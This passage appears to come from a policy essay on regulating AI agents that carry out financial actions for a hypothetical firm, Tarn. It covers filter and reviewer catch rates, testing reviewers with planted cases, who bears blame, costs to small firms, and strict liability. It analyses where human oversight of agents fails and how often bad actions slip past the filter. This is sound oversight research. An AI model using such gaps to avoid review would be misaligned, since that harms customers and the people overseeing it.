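Improving the filter can be expensive. If reaching 90% meant sending 5,000 actions a day to review instead of 2,000, the approver would need 23 more reviewers. They would cost about £14,000 a day and stop 17 or 18 more bad actions, or roughly £790 for each one.

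Whether that is worth it depends on what the bad actions cost. Suppose 240 of the 250 cost the customer £50 each, and ten are large transfers that cost £20,000 each:

| | Bad actions that go through | Customers' losses a day |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 250 | £212,000 |
| Filter sends 80% of all kinds, reviewers catch 70% | 110 | £93,280 |
| As above, but all large transfers get 20 minutes and reviewers catch 90% of the bad ones | 107 | £25,280 |

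Reviewing large transfers properly cuts losses by almost three-quarters but barely changes the number of bad actions, so a regulator that judged the scheme by its error count would miss nearly all of the improvement.

The 90% figure is optimistic, given how often wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. If reviewers fall short of it on large transfers, customers lose another £20,000 a day for every ten percentage points, which is more than the whole review team costs. The best reviewers and the most training should therefore go to those 100 cases.

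### Testing reviewers with planted cases

The approver can estimate the reviewers' catch rate by planting bad cases among the real ones. Airport X-ray machines do this by inserting pictures of weapons into images of passengers' bags. In Tarn's case, the software cancels the planted action whatever the reviewer decides, so no money moves.

Suppose the approver plants 100 bad cases over a month, and reviewers catch 70. The usual formula for the margin of error, at 95% confidence, is:

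**margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)**

With *p* at 0.7 and *n* at 100, the margin is nine percentage points, so the true catch rate is probably between 61% and 79%. With the same filter, that range means 92 to 128 bad actions go through each day. Halving the margin takes four times as many planted cases, and reducing it to three points takes about 900, which is only 2% of a month's reviews.

The results are much less reliable for individual reviewers. With 20 reviewers, each sees about five planted cases. A reviewer whose true catch rate is 70% has a one in six chance of catching two or fewer, so in a typical month about three of the 20 would do that badly by chance. The approver should combine several months of results before it disciplines anyone.

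Planted cases can also be too easy. An approver that writes its own tests has a reason to make them obvious, so the regulator should supply them, preferably by adapting real mistakes from other firms. The regulator should also include some valid requests that look odd, to check whether reviewers reject requests just because they are unfamiliar.

The filter needs the same test. The 48,000 actions that bypass review include 50 bad ones, or about one in 960. An inspector who checked 1,000 of them at random would find no bad ones about 35% of the time. Planting bad requests among those going into the filter shows much faster how often it misses them.

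### Who is asking for approval rules

The FSB (2026) published a list of more than 120 respondents. Most are banks, trade bodies, consultancies or technology companies, and one is Binance. Only a few are public-interest groups, such as Finance Watch and Better Markets.

Like Certavixx Technologies, other respondents would benefit from the controls they propose. Sprung discloses that she founded GOLDAi, whose prototype uses parts of her design, and that she has applied for a patent on some of the design. Armesto and Kolb work for Taller Technologies, a software company. Seranthaiya, who responded in a personal capacity, designs AI systems for financial firms at Amazon Web Services.

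GFMA has the opposite interest, because it represents the banks and other financial firms that would have to pay for reviewers. It asked the FSB to avoid language that might require human oversight of every use. It said that for lower-risk and internal work, automated controls could be more sustainable than manual steps that add no value. Tarn's 48,000 routine actions fit that description. The FSB's final guidance focuses on higher-risk uses and calls for more intensive human oversight there, as The Express Tribune reported.

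A commercial interest doesn't make a proposal wrong, and the people who build these systems know where they fail. The lack of evidence is a bigger problem, because Sprung reports no comparison with other designs, and Armesto and Kolb present their claims as hypotheses for others to test.

### Oversight that people cannot perform

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies do harm by making it look acceptable to use a faulty system as long as a person checks it.

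Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm suits the decision and to give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the algorithm.

The scheme for Tarn can meet his demand for evidence. Before the agents may propose a type of action, the approver's reviewers must pass a test on planted cases. To show with reasonable confidence that they catch more than 70%, they would need to catch about 78 out of 100. If they fail, the agents stay barred from proposing that type of action. A result like the 13.6% at Anthropic would therefore keep the agents barred, whereas under most of the rules described earlier no one would discover it.

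Green also asks whether anyone should hand this decision to a machine at all, and measuring the catch rate doesn't settle that. Reviewers might be excellent at spotting unsuitable pension transfers while the agents persuade thousands of people to consider transfers they would never otherwise have thought about. A legislature has to address that risk when it decides which actions to bar, and it should decide before companies have built businesses on those actions.

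### Blaming the nearest human

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, described a related danger in her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in an automated system, a human operator with little real control can take the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Many accounts blamed the pilots, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in those conditions.

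At Tarn, the obvious person to blame is a reviewer with three minutes for each case. The scheme tries to keep the blame from falling on reviewers by making the two firms pay for customers' losses. A reviewer faces discipline only for what they control, such as signing without opening the evidence. The approver's senior manager answers for the workload and the catch rate. Reviewers can also refuse any case they don't have time to check, and the approver may not count this against them.

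This reduces the personal risk that is supposed to make an approver careful. That trade-off is probably worthwhile for the three-minute cases, where a reviewer handles 130 a day and will certainly miss some errors. Personal responsibility is fairer for a £300,000 pension transfer, which a qualified specialist has 20 minutes to review.

An approving firm can become a crumple zone too. If Tarn could avoid liability by pointing to the approver's signature, it would have little reason to fix its agents, and a small approver might go bankrupt over claims that Tarn's software had caused. Letting customers claim from either firm prevents this.

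### Cost, delay and small firms

In this scheme, 96% of actions go through immediately, and the other 2,000 a day are delayed for review. Reviewers will also refuse some sound actions. If they allowed 94% of the sound actions they reviewed, as Yan's participants did, they would block about 108 sound actions a day, along with 143 bad ones. Some customers would miss a payment or a deadline because a sound action was blocked. A second reviewer should look at any refusal that a customer challenges, and the approver should publish how often the second reviewer disagrees.

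The scheme also favours large firms, because some costs are the same for firms of any size. If Tarn changes its model every month, checking 3,000 proposals each time costs about £166,000 a year. Tarn's agents take 12.5 million actions over 250 working days, so this adds 1.3p per action. A competitor with a hundredth of the volume would pay £1.32 per action. It would also need six working days to collect 3,000 proposals, even if the new version handled everything.

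According to Turner, the FSB accepts that smaller organisations may need more proportionate safeguards. Simply checking their agents less would put their customers at greater risk. A better concession would be to let small firms that use the same agent share one approval, or to let a new firm start after fewer checks if it accepts a low cap on the total money its agents can move. The cap could rise as evidence accumulates.

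### Strict liability without prior approval

A legislator could instead let Tarn's agents act without anyone's approval and make Tarn pay for every loss they cause, even if Tarn was careful. Lawyers call this strict liability. The UK introduced a similar rule for bank transfers in October 2024, requiring payment firms to refund most victims of scams, up to £85,000 a claim.

If Tarn expected to pay for all its agents' mistakes, it would review the large transfers. Six reviewers could handle them for £3,600 a day and prevent £180,000 of losses. It would probably not hire the other 14, who would cost £8,400 a day and prevent only £6,720 of losses from the smaller mistakes. Those reviews would save money only if the average small mistake cost more than about £63.

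Strict liability would therefore have the advantage of producing the most valuable checks without a regulator having to specify them, while leaving out checks that cost more than they save. Tarn could also replace reviewers with software as soon as the software did the job better, without waiting for a rule change.

The scheme works only if enough customers claim. The six reviewers are worthwhile for Tarn only if at least 2% of the customers who lose £20,000 ask for it back. The share could plausibly be lower, since very few US patients appeal when an insurer denies a claim. A pension saver who discovered the loss years later would also have to prove that the agent's mistake caused it, rather than their own instructions.

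Tarn also needs enough money to pay, which Equity for Growth did not have. Compulsory insurance would help, but the insurer would want to know who checks the large transfers and how well, and might demand something like an approver.

For small mistakes that customers notice quickly, strict liability with automatic refunds looks better than individual sign-off. On these figures, Tarn should move most of the 1,900 three-minute cases into class approval, keep reviewing a sample to measure the error rate, and refund customers for mistakes. More than twice as many bad actions would go through, but losses and review together would cost slightly less, about £35,600 a day instead of £37,280, not counting the sample reviews. The 100 large cases should still wait for an approver, because a customer may find the mistake only after Tarn has closed.
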